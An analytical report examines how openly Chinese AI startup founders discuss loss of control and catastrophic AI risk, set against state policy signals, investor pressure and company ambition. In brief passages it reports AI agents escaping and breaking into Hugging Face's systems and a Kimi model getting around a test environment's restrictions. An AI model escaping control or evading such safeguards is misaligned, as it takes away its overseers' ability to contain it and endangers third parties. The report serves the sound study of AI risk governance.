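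In September 2024 a standards committee working under the regulator published an AI safety framework. The framework did not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. A year later the committee added a principle of "preventing loss of control". On the regulator's website, an expert said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

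Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, spoke about AI risk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. According to Concordia AI, he called unchecked competition between countries over AI a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore. He also said that a driver cannot accelerate with confidence if the brakes don't work. MiniMax joined the Seoul commitments seventeen days later, but the deadline for publishing a safety framework explains that timing better than Ding's speech does.

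Xi Jinping went further at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) on 17 July 2026, calling for better measures to "forestall loss of control" and saying that AI must always remain under human control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's *Forum* that this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI.

Xi's meaning is less clear. Arcesati points out that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and she is not sure that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI in the way safety researchers do. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, thinks officials treated the safety of the models themselves as a distant concern while Chinese models lagged, but took it more seriously as the models approached the frontier.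 If so, founders would have had the same reason to take it more seriously, even without pressure from officials.

The table pairs each signal with a remark by a startup leader that followed it.

| Official signal | A remark that followed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023: ambassador calls for a stop button | Tang, lecture on "intent alignment", August 2023 or later | 2 |
| July 2024: Party resolution on AI safety | Tang, slide on the safety of superintelligence, second half of 2024 | 3 |
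| September 2024: first safety framework | Wang Xiaochuan on OpenAI's board, the same month | 1 |
| January 2025: Ding at Davos | Jiang Daxin, "We have no fear", May 2025 | 0 |
| September 2025: second framework | Zhang Peng calls superintelligence too vague to date, 30 September | 0 |
| July 2026: Xi at WAIC | Jiang on finance models, September 2026 | 0 |
| September 2026: third framework | Tang on self-improving AI and human oversight, reported 2 November | 3, from a summary |

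Tang made both grade 3 remarks, and neither is good evidence that officials prompted him. He had already put superalignment on a slide in Vienna in May 2024, two months before the Party resolution. Zhang Peng had signed the scientists' red lines that March. The other founders said no more about loss of control after the official signals than before, so they don't seem to have been waiting for permission.

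### Yan Junjie and the Premier

On 19 January 2026, Yan attended a symposium in Beijing where Premier Li Qiang asked for opinions on the annual government report and the draft of the next Five-Year Plan. He was the second founder of a large-model company to attend such a meeting, after Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, according to Geopolitechs' *MiniMax Founder Becomes Second AI Entrepreneur to Meet China's Premier*. The other guests included a badminton player, a choreographer and the chairman of the state electricity grid. Yu Xiaohui, who heads the think tank that follows up on the AIIA safety pledge, also spoke. MiniMax had signed the pledge.

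The invitation is a sign of closeness to the state but reveals little about Yan's views. The official account merges the guests' remarks into a paragraph of praise for the government's economic policy, with suggestions from each person's field. It attributes nothing specific to Yan and does not mention AI.

There is also no sign that the meeting made him more cautious. Yan did not warn about loss of control at WAIC six months earlier, in his *Global Times* interview after the symposium, or in his podcast interview in November. Because he was already silent on this risk, his case cannot show whether closeness to the state silences founders.

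The state may have made it easier to talk about AGI. In 2017, readers could safely take 通用人工智能 in government documents to mean general-purpose AI. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), that reading no longer works, because the 2026 Five-Year Plan lists the term separately from general-purpose large models. By then, a founder who said he wanted to build AGI was using the government's term.

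Tang's staff letter of 11 July 2026 is better evidence of official influence on wording. He wrote that Zhipu was founded on the principle that AI should serve national strategic purposes, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. He also wanted the company's models to be loyal to national law. But he took a side on an open question. Reuters had just reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the best Chinese models, and Tang argued that security comes from openness and broad oversight, not from technical barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) notes that Xi endorsed open-source AI at WAIC six days after the letter.

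The letter fits Logogram's account of leeway well. Tang's argument also suited his company, which had just released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and sell.

### Investors and the listing documents

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gave their founders a new reason to sound confident. Listing also required the companies to publish prospectuses with a section on risks. Whether either prospectus mentions loss of control remains unverified. Even if one does, the mention would be weak evidence of what the founder thinks, because a prospectus is a legal document.

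A company's lawyers and bankers draft the risk section of its prospectus, and its directors can be liable if the prospectus misleads investors. The drafters therefore have a strong incentive to include anything that might later hurt the share price, since an omission could lead to a lawsuit and an extra warning does them almost no harm. A founder giving an interview has an incentive to leave risks out, because a warning could become a headline and nobody will sue him for omitting it.

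A warning's grade also depends on who would be harmed. In an invented example, a prospectus includes the warning "Our models may act in ways we did not intend, which could damage our reputation." This sounds slightly like loss of control, but the harm is to the company, so it would be grade 1. Lawyers have little reason to mention human extinction in a prospectus, because they write its warnings to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

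Anthropic warned investors of existential dangers in its prospectus, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), an opinion column in The Korea Times. Its leaders had been talking about those dangers for years, so leaving them out would have contradicted their earlier statements. What founders say can shape what their companies disclose, and a company whose founder has never mentioned extinction has no earlier warnings to repeat.

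The Anthropic case also weakens the idea that founders keep quiet because they need investors. Anthropic was preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development. A Chinese founder could reply that this is easier for a company in the lead. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가*, a commentary on a South Korean news site, similarly argues that high safety standards set by the leaders raise the cost of catching up.

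A company that is behind has a harder time persuading investors to accept a slowdown. Zhipu was raising US$5 billion at about the time of Amodei's proposal, and planned to spend it on its next model, computing infrastructure and a system that trains itself. Tang could hardly have told investors in that share sale that the industry should slow down. That is a plausible reason for him to oppose a pause, but not to avoid discussing danger altogether. He spoke more modestly about superintelligence at the AGI-Next summit, just after the listing, than he had in his 2024 lectures, but by July he was writing to staff about constraints on powerful models.

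### Does the audience matter?

The founders' remarks differ from one audience to another, as the table shows.

| Audience | Examples | Question about danger? | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign reporters | Zhang Peng at the GLM-4.6 launch, 2025 | None reported | 0 |
| Chinese technology press | Yang Zhilin and Wang, 2024 | Yes, to Yang | 2 |
| State media | Yan in *Global Times*, Wang on Yangshipin, 2026 | None reported | 0 |
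| Government-backed conferences | Yan at WAIC, 2024 and 2025 | None reported | 2, for treating alignment as product quality; no danger named |
| Investors | Jiang, Zhang Peng and Yan, 2025–2026 | About jobs, to Zhang Peng | 1 |
| Lecture audiences | Tang, 2023–2024 | None reported | 3 |
| Staff | Tang and Yan, July 2026 | Not applicable | 2 |

Most of these differences probably come from the founders rather than their audiences. Yan, for example, named no danger at a government-backed conference, in a state newspaper, to his own staff or on a foreign shareholder's podcast. The closest comparison is Tang, who reused his Vienna diagram in a lecture in Chinese and was more explicit about safety there. If he had wanted to impress foreigners with his concern, he would have been more explicit in Vienna.

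The questions founders were asked seem to have affected what they said more than their audiences did. Yang discussed Hinton's warnings and the protection of humanity only because Tencent News asked him to. The other interviewers mostly asked about competition, products and timing, and the founders answered accordingly. State media may have deliberately avoided the dangers of AI, but the technology press rarely asked about them either.

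Founders could have talked about the dangers of AI and stayed close to public opinion if they also said the dangers were manageable. Tse described a survey from after the launch of ChatGPT in which Chinese respondents thought AGI might pose an existential risk but should go ahead, because they considered the risks largely controllable. In a more recent survey, around 80% of students thought AI would do more good than harm. He linked this optimism to people's experience of economic growth, as China's income per person has risen more than 140-fold within his parents' lifetime.

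People who are afraid to speak on stage may speak more freely in private, so private conversations are a useful check on public statements. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society talked to people from Chinese laboratories and government circles at WAIC in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he reports that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, which they already find burdensome, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

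This suggests that there isn't much private alarm behind the public silence. But people in those conversations were also speaking to an audience. Several told Graylin that American limits on chip sales make AI less safe, because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. They may have been using safety to argue against limits they already opposed. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more impressed by the progress of Chinese safety research. His examples are mostly research institutes and don't include the startups' founders.

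### The test of 2026

By the autumn of 2026, any founder who had been waiting for permission to discuss loss of control could point to Xi's speech. In September, Amodei proposed slowing the development of frontier models, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. After that, a founder who hadn't wanted to be the first executive to raise the subject no longer had that reason to stay silent.

According to The Korea Times, Beijing planned for loss of control but dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that China should not restrict AI development because of fears about it, the Russian news site SIA reported, though he accepted limits on systems that might change their own goals. A founder could therefore talk about losing control without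 difficulty, but supporting a pause would have meant contradicting influential people.

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, went furthest in arguing against slowing down. He wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating, and said developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel those risks too. This assumes that the first signs of danger will be small enough to learn from. If they are not, a country that speeds up to find them would have less time to respond.

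Tang is the only leader of the five startups with a known response. His July letter, written before Xi's speech, went into more detail about safety than The Standard's account suggested. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* reports that he wanted to stop adding external safety measures to finished models and instead build human ethics, social norms and national law into the values a model learns. He planned to spend on the order of 10 billion yuan on interpretability, to help Zhipu check whether a model had really learned those values. This plan is much more concrete than his 2024 slides, but it would still have to work for models that anyone can download and retrain.

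In the same letter, Tang cited an argument from Google DeepMind that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever surpassed a person. If the number of AGI systems the world can run grows tenfold each year, it reaches 100 million in five years, which implies a starting number of about 1,000. Tang considered these systems collectively equivalent to superintelligence because they would share one underlying model and copy one another's experience freely. In the commentary's account, he offers this as a forecast without a warning, though it should worry anyone who thinks control is difficult.

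Tang was dismissive of the debate itself. According to the other OhmyNews commentary, he thinks that as long as models have not reached true AGI, the safety issues people are discussing "may still be a low-level problem". The quotation is a Korean translation of a Chinese remark, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight. His claim also depends heavily on what he means by AGI, which he defined in the July letter as the combined intelligence of all humanity, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity.

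By that definition, almost any accident before AGI is a low-level problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they needed nothing like a new theory of physics to do it. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face used Zhipu's own GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack. The remark also leaves little time for preparation, because researchers would have to develop their methods before AGI arrives.

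In the autumn Tang spoke about the risks more directly. Li (2026) reported in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* on 2 November that Tang considered AI that improves its own development a critical route to AGI, and that it could transform research "while creating new risks for human oversight". The headline calls this a warning. It is provisionally grade 3 and does not count as a remark on catastrophic risk, because the words are the reporter's summary and do not describe how oversight would fail or how bad the result might be.

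Tang may have been following official language, since the third safety framework, published on 14 September, had raised the possibility of AI improving itself beyond human control. He may equally have been responding to his own company's work. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which would give the company practical reasons to think about supervising it.

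The evidence on the other four is thinner. Accounts of Jiang's September speech and Yan's November interview contain nothing about the pace of development, and Wang's July interviews were about making money from medicine. Yang had the most obvious occasion to comment. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Loss of control had therefore become a question about his own product, if only on a small scale. It is unclear whether any reporter has asked him about it.

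On 16 November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with human expectations and that threatens human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. The warning is grade 4 on this report's scale, higher than anything the five startups' leaders have said in their own words. There is no record of any of them repeating it by early December, but that gave them less than three weeks to do so.

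## Did the ambition to build AGI make founders more or less willing to discuss catastrophe?

Founders who set out to build AGI must believe that AI can become very powerful, and the warnings about catastrophe concern very powerful AI. That belief might lead them to talk about the danger or give them a reason to keep quiet about it. If ambition had either effect, the most ambitious founders should have spoken differently from the others, or founders should have changed what they said when their companies changed their aims.

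### Three hypotheses

ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* is an invented debate, set in early 2025, between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to build AGI. The believer argues that people who don't believe in truly transformative AI have no reason to worry about extinction. By this argument, the ambition to build AGI could make founders more willing to discuss catastrophe. Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, said that the most powerful AI at the time was far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there, so he had little reason to give a warning. A founder who expects AGI within a few years has much more reason to give one. But the argument shows only that people who worry about extinction must believe in powerful AI, and a founder who believes in it may still expect it to be safe.

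Ambitious founders might also gain standing by warning about AI's dangers. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an article on the site of Tsinghua University's centre for international security, argues that companies define AI risk in ways that favour them. OpenAI's emphasis on alignment, for example, draws attention to both a real technical problem and the company's research strengths. Chinese founders had a further reason to do the same, since investors could be sceptical of AGI. Allen Zhu Xiaohu, a prominent venture capitalist, called AGI's advocates "delusional" in 2024, according to ChinaTalk, and said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in it. To a sceptical investor, a warning that a company's models could become dangerous is also a claim that the company can build something powerful.

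The opposite hypothesis is that ambition discourages such talk because warnings of danger alarm investors and regulators. Alibaba could survive a ban on AGI because it has shopping and cloud businesses, but a startup whose whole purpose is AGI might not. Its founder risks more if a warning persuades a regulator to slow the company down or an investor to sell. The Chinese startups also had little money to spare. In early 2025 none of the major ones was worth more than US$3.3 billion, and Moonshot had US$1 billion from Alibaba while OpenAI had US$14 billion from Microsoft. A founder who has staked his career on AGI may also not want to think that it could end badly.

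The third hypothesis is that the differences between founders come from academic ties or foreign business rather than ambition. A professor works with people who publish on AI risk, gets invitations to sign their statements, and can lecture without investors in the room. A company with foreign customers may get safety questions that its domestic clients rarely ask. If this hypothesis is right, a founder's remarks should stay much the same when his company becomes more or less ambitious.

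### How seriously Chinese developers take AGI

The first two hypotheses assume that founders mean what they say about AGI, and published analyses disagree about how seriously Chinese developers take it. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won its debate, mainly because there was no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon. The sceptic also pointed out that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were. But ChinaTalk made an exception for startup founders, naming Yang Zhilin and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng as people who dreamed of AGI.

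The best evidence of the founders' ambition to build AGI is what they said. Yang called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie compared the road to it to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of 1934–35. Tang Jie said that Zhipu was doing AGI research "around superintelligence and superalignment". Of these quotations, only Tang's mentions safety.

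Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) found that Chinese technology leaders talked about AGI openly and often, although Beijing did not seem focused on reaching it first. It quotes Zhang Peng as saying that Zhipu's "original goal is to explore what AGI ultimately is". But Chan also thought that Chinese leaders did not give the very short timelines common among American ones. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said on The Cognitive Revolution that Chinese entrepreneurs cared more about technological self-sufficiency, useful products and profit than about a finish line. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says that Chinese developers talk less about AGI as a turning point in history, and names only Liang and Eddie Wu of Alibaba as exceptions.

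Other analysts think this understates Chinese ambition. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes AGI as a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. Elsewhere, CSET notes that China is pursuing several routes to AGI, including systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. In 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, an article in The Wire China, a business magazine, attributed the "misconception" that Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier to analysts who treat Beijing's emphasis on economic uses of AI as a sign that China is "not AGI-pilled".

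Much of this disagreement arises because the sources ask different questions. ChinaTalk uses "AGI-pilled" to mean expecting AI to surpass people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades. CSET counts anyone pursuing AGI by any route, including people who may expect it to take much longer, so both can be right. Most of the sceptical evidence is also about the government, and founders can believe in AGI even if officials do not.

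Chan's and Tse's point about timelines fits some of the five startups better than others. Yang, Tang and Wang Xiaochuan all gave dates, between 2027 and about 2033, while Yan and Jiang Daxin are not known to have given one of their own. In his July 2026 letter, Tang promised two years of investment aimed at the next stage on the way to AGI, according to etnet's *智譜創始人唐傑︰未來兩年戰略性投入四大核心引擎，直指AGI下一個技術高地*. OhmyNews appears to have misread the letter in a subheading saying that AGI was two years away.

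### Ambition and risk talk compared

As a proxy for ambition, each company gets one point for stating that AGI is its aim, one if a leader has given a date for AGI, and one if it still trains leading general models. The table shows each company's score at the end of 2025 beside the most serious remark about risk that one of its leaders had made in his own words since 2023, rated on the 0-to-4 scale. Joint statements don't count.

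| Company and speaker | AGI as stated aim | Date for AGI | Trains leading general models | Signs | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu: Tang Jie, Zhang Peng | Yes | About 2033 (Tang) | Yes | 3 | 3 (Tang) |
| Moonshot: Yang Zhilin | Yes | Early 2027, "to some degree" | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| MiniMax: Yan Junjie | Yes | None known | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| StepFun: Jiang Daxin | Yes | None known | Yes | 2 | 0 |
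| Baichuan: Wang Xiaochuan | Unclear | 2030 | Not since 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba: Eddie Wu | Yes, from 2025 | None known | Yes | 2 | 0 |
| DeepSeek: Liang Wenfeng | Yes | None known | Yes | 2 | Too little evidence |
| ByteDance: Li Hang | Unclear | None known | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Baidu: Robin Li | No | None known | Yes | 1 | 0, from one remark |

The count is crude because it gives a vague aim the same weight as an expensive training run. Some entries are also debatable. MiniMax gets a point for its aim because Yan said the company believed AGI would become a reality, but a MiniMax vice-president, Xue (2026), described its goal to an audience at Fudan University as sharing intelligence with everyone, which a company could do without building AGI.

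The more ambitious of the five startups tend to have higher grades. Zhipu has three signs of ambition and the only grade 3, while StepFun is the main exception, with two signs and a grade 0. But Yang and Yan received their grade 2 without naming a danger, and none of the five startups' leaders said anything that counts as a remark on catastrophic risk, so the more ambitious startups did not differ from the others on that measure.

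The larger companies don't show the pattern either. Wu had two signs and a grade 0, while Li Hang of ByteDance had one sign and a grade 1. The evidence on DeepSeek's Liang is too thin to grade him, although Chan reports a grade 1 warning from a senior DeepSeek researcher, who said in 2025 that AI could take over human work within 10 to 20 years.

### How little five cases can prove

Even the clearest possible result from five companies would be weak evidence. Suppose two of the five founders were the most ambitious, and only those two spoke of catastrophe. There are 10 ways to choose two founders from five, so if ambition had no effect and every pair was equally likely to speak, the chance of this match would be 1 in 10. By convention, many researchers call a result significant only if the chance of a coincidence is below 1 in 20, so even a perfect match would not be significant.

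The chance of a coincidence is higher if other patterns would also have seemed convincing. If a researcher would have been equally impressed to find the two least ambitious founders speaking, the chance is 2 in 10. A researcher can also choose how to define ambition. If stated aims, dates and spending on training gave three different pairs of most ambitious founders, the chance that the two speakers matched one of those pairs would be 3 in 10.

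The real result is much weaker than the imagined one. Only Zhipu reached grade 3, and it is one of the two companies with three signs of ambition. Even if ambition had no effect, there would be a 2 in 5 chance that the only company to reach that grade was one of those two.

Comparing more companies would give stronger evidence if their founders spoke independently of one another. With six companies, three of them ambitious, if the founders of three companies picked at random discussed catastrophe, the chance that those would be the three ambitious companies is 1 in 20. But Tang taught Yang at Tsinghua, where Zhang Peng and Wang also studied, and the founders talk to the same journalists at the same conferences. Counting them as separate cases therefore exaggerates the evidence.

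It is also hard to separate ambition from background in Tang's case, because he works at Zhipu, one of the two most ambitious startups, and is the only professor among these leaders. Comparing him with Zhang Peng, who runs the same company with the same aim, is a better test. In their own words, Tang reached grade 3 and Zhang never went above grade 1. The company's ambition cannot explain this difference, but their jobs might. However, Zhang signed graver statements than Tang did, so the comparison may reflect how each man speaks in public more than how worried he is.

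Having customers abroad explains less about which founders discussed catastrophe. MiniMax sells to consumers abroad and joined the Seoul commitments, but Yan did not name any dangers. Foreign customers may make a company more willing to sign a pledge without making its founder more willing to talk about catastrophe.

### When a company's aims changed

Changes within one company are better evidence than differences between companies, because the founder, his education and most of his circumstances stay the same. If ambition encourages talk of catastrophe, a founder should talk about it more when his company becomes more ambitious and less when it scales back. If ambition discourages such talk, he should do the opposite.

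| Company | Change in ambition | Grades before | Grades after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan | Down: stopped training new general models, spring 2025 | 1, 0 (September 2024) | 0, 1, 0 (December 2025 to February 2026) |
| Alibaba | Up: AGI as a goal from February 2025, superintelligence from September | None known | Wu: 0, 0; Jack Ma: 1 |
| MiniMax | Up: Yan gives up his salary until AGI, 10 July 2026 | 0 (January 2026) | 0 (November 2026) |
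| Zhipu | Up: AGI ahead of short-term revenue, 11 July 2026 | Tang: 0 (January 2026) | Tang: 2 in the letter, then 3 from a press summary |

Baichuan is the only one of the five startups whose ambition clearly fell. Wang did not speak more freely about danger after he stopped trying to build AGI first, which suggests that ambition had not been keeping him quiet. He gave his date for AGI after that, so he still believed in it, but the belief didn't lead him to warn anyone.

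At about the same time, 01.AI, the sixth of the "little tigers", backed away from foundation models, the large general models on which other products depend. It had done so by the time of ChinaTalk's debate, and it joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. A company that is giving up on frontier models loses little by promising not to release a dangerous one, so signing the pledge doesn't necessarily mean that its founder has become more worried.

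Alibaba's ambition rose twice in 2025. ChinaTalk reports that in February Wu called AGI the company's "ultimate goal". He argued that AGI would create the largest industry on Earth because it would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can, and wages make up half of the world's economic output. In September he asked how people would coexist with superintelligence, but his grade was still 0. His ambition seems to have led him to the question, since someone selling only cloud storage would have no need to ask it.

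Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, was more concerned. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that he warned that AI did not yet understand human preferences and called for strong AI safety education. That account is an AI-written summary, so it cannot support a firm grade. Lin was probably speaking at the AGI-Next summit two days earlier. His remark is missing from the half of the transcript that ChinaTalk translated, so Tang's apparent silence about risk at the same summit is weaker evidence than it looks.

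Zhipu best supports the view that ambition encourages talk of risk. In his letter of July 2026, Tang said that safety governance was the part of the plan he most wanted to emphasise, according to 星岛头条's *智谱内部信揭Touch High战略 直指AGI是下一个高地 「不登顶，就是失败」* (2026). His ambitions gave him an obvious reason to think about how people would stay in control. Zhipu wanted thousands of agents to work together as a society, and a system that could rewrite its own code inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside. OhmyNews adds that Tang had once talked about companies run by one person and now expected companies with nobody in them.

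It is less clear that Zhipu became more ambitious in July. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* describes a change of direction, but the text of the letter, which Wallstreetcn republished, presents AGI as the company's long-standing goal. Tang wrote that Zhipu had already committed fully to foundation model research in January, when it listed its shares. On the day of the listing, he told staff that Zhipu aimed to lead the world in large language models that year, according to TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026* (2026). Two days later, he gave his grade 0 talk at AGI-Next. Zhipu's ambition may therefore have risen most sharply in January, before that talk.

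Tang's remarks over a longer period also don't closely follow his ambition. AGI was his goal throughout, but between 2023 and 2026 his remarks went from grade 2 to 3, down to 0, and back up to 3.

Zhipu had a business reason to present AGI differently to investors. In a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, Zhipu (2026) used the formula "AGI Commercial Value = Upper Bound of Intelligence × Token Consumption Scale", where tokens are the small pieces of text that models process and customers pay for. A failure that led customers to stop using a model would lower token consumption, but harm to people who are not customers would not affect the result. The formula is meant to explain the company's revenue, so it is not surprising that it omits danger, but it shows how a company can talk constantly about AGI without needing to mention risk.

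Yan's letter to MiniMax staff went out one day before Tang's. Both men led Chinese AI companies that had listed in Hong Kong that January, and both told their employees that AGI came first, but Tang wrote about safety at length and Yan apparently did not. Their academic positions or their share prices might explain the difference. Zhipu's value had grown about tenfold since its listing, Wallstreetcn reported, while Yan was writing to reassure people after a fall in MiniMax's shares. But Tang's grade 3 remark on self-improving AI, reported in November, came after Zhipu's shares had fallen far from their peak, which suggests that he did not need a high share price to speak.

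### How often anyone asked

The founders' silence would be stronger evidence if interviewers had asked them about danger more often. The known interviews with the five startups' leaders contain only three direct questions about the dangers of advanced AI, all of which Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News asked Yang in one conversation in February 2024. Fang Sanwen asked Zhang Peng about jobs, a lesser harm. There is no record of anyone asking Tang, Yan, Jiang or Wang whether AI could escape human control or kill large numbers of people.

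A founder's silence about catastrophe is weaker evidence of unwillingness to discuss it when nobody asked him. Suppose a founder would raise the subject unprompted in 1 of every 20 interviews. He would go five interviews without mentioning it about 77% of the time (0.95^5). If he would name a danger half the time when asked directly, he would avoid doing so three times in a row only 1 time in 8. Yang's three questions came in one interview, so they aren't independent, but his answers are still better evidence than several speeches in which Yan or Jiang never raised the subject.

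Yang is therefore the best single case for the view that ambition discourages talk of catastrophe. He showed three signs of ambition, was asked the question, and named no danger. When he raised fear of AI at AGI-Next, according to ChinaTalk, he quoted an answer from Kimi, his company's own chatbot, that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. Yang treated the ambition as a reason to set the fear aside. Zhang Hongjiang shared Yang's confidence in larger models but warned of extinction. He belonged to a research institute and had no startup to protect, which fits both the view that ambition discourages such talk and the view that background explains the difference.

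Ambition may also affect which founders are asked about catastrophic risk. Zhang Xiaojun's question about protecting humanity followed from Yang's own prediction of an enormous AGI company. Founders who describe their work in those terms invite more questions about its consequences than those who talk about phones or medical records, so they would appear more often in the record on the subject even if they were no more willing to discuss it. However, Yan also talked about AGI and is not known to have been asked such questions.
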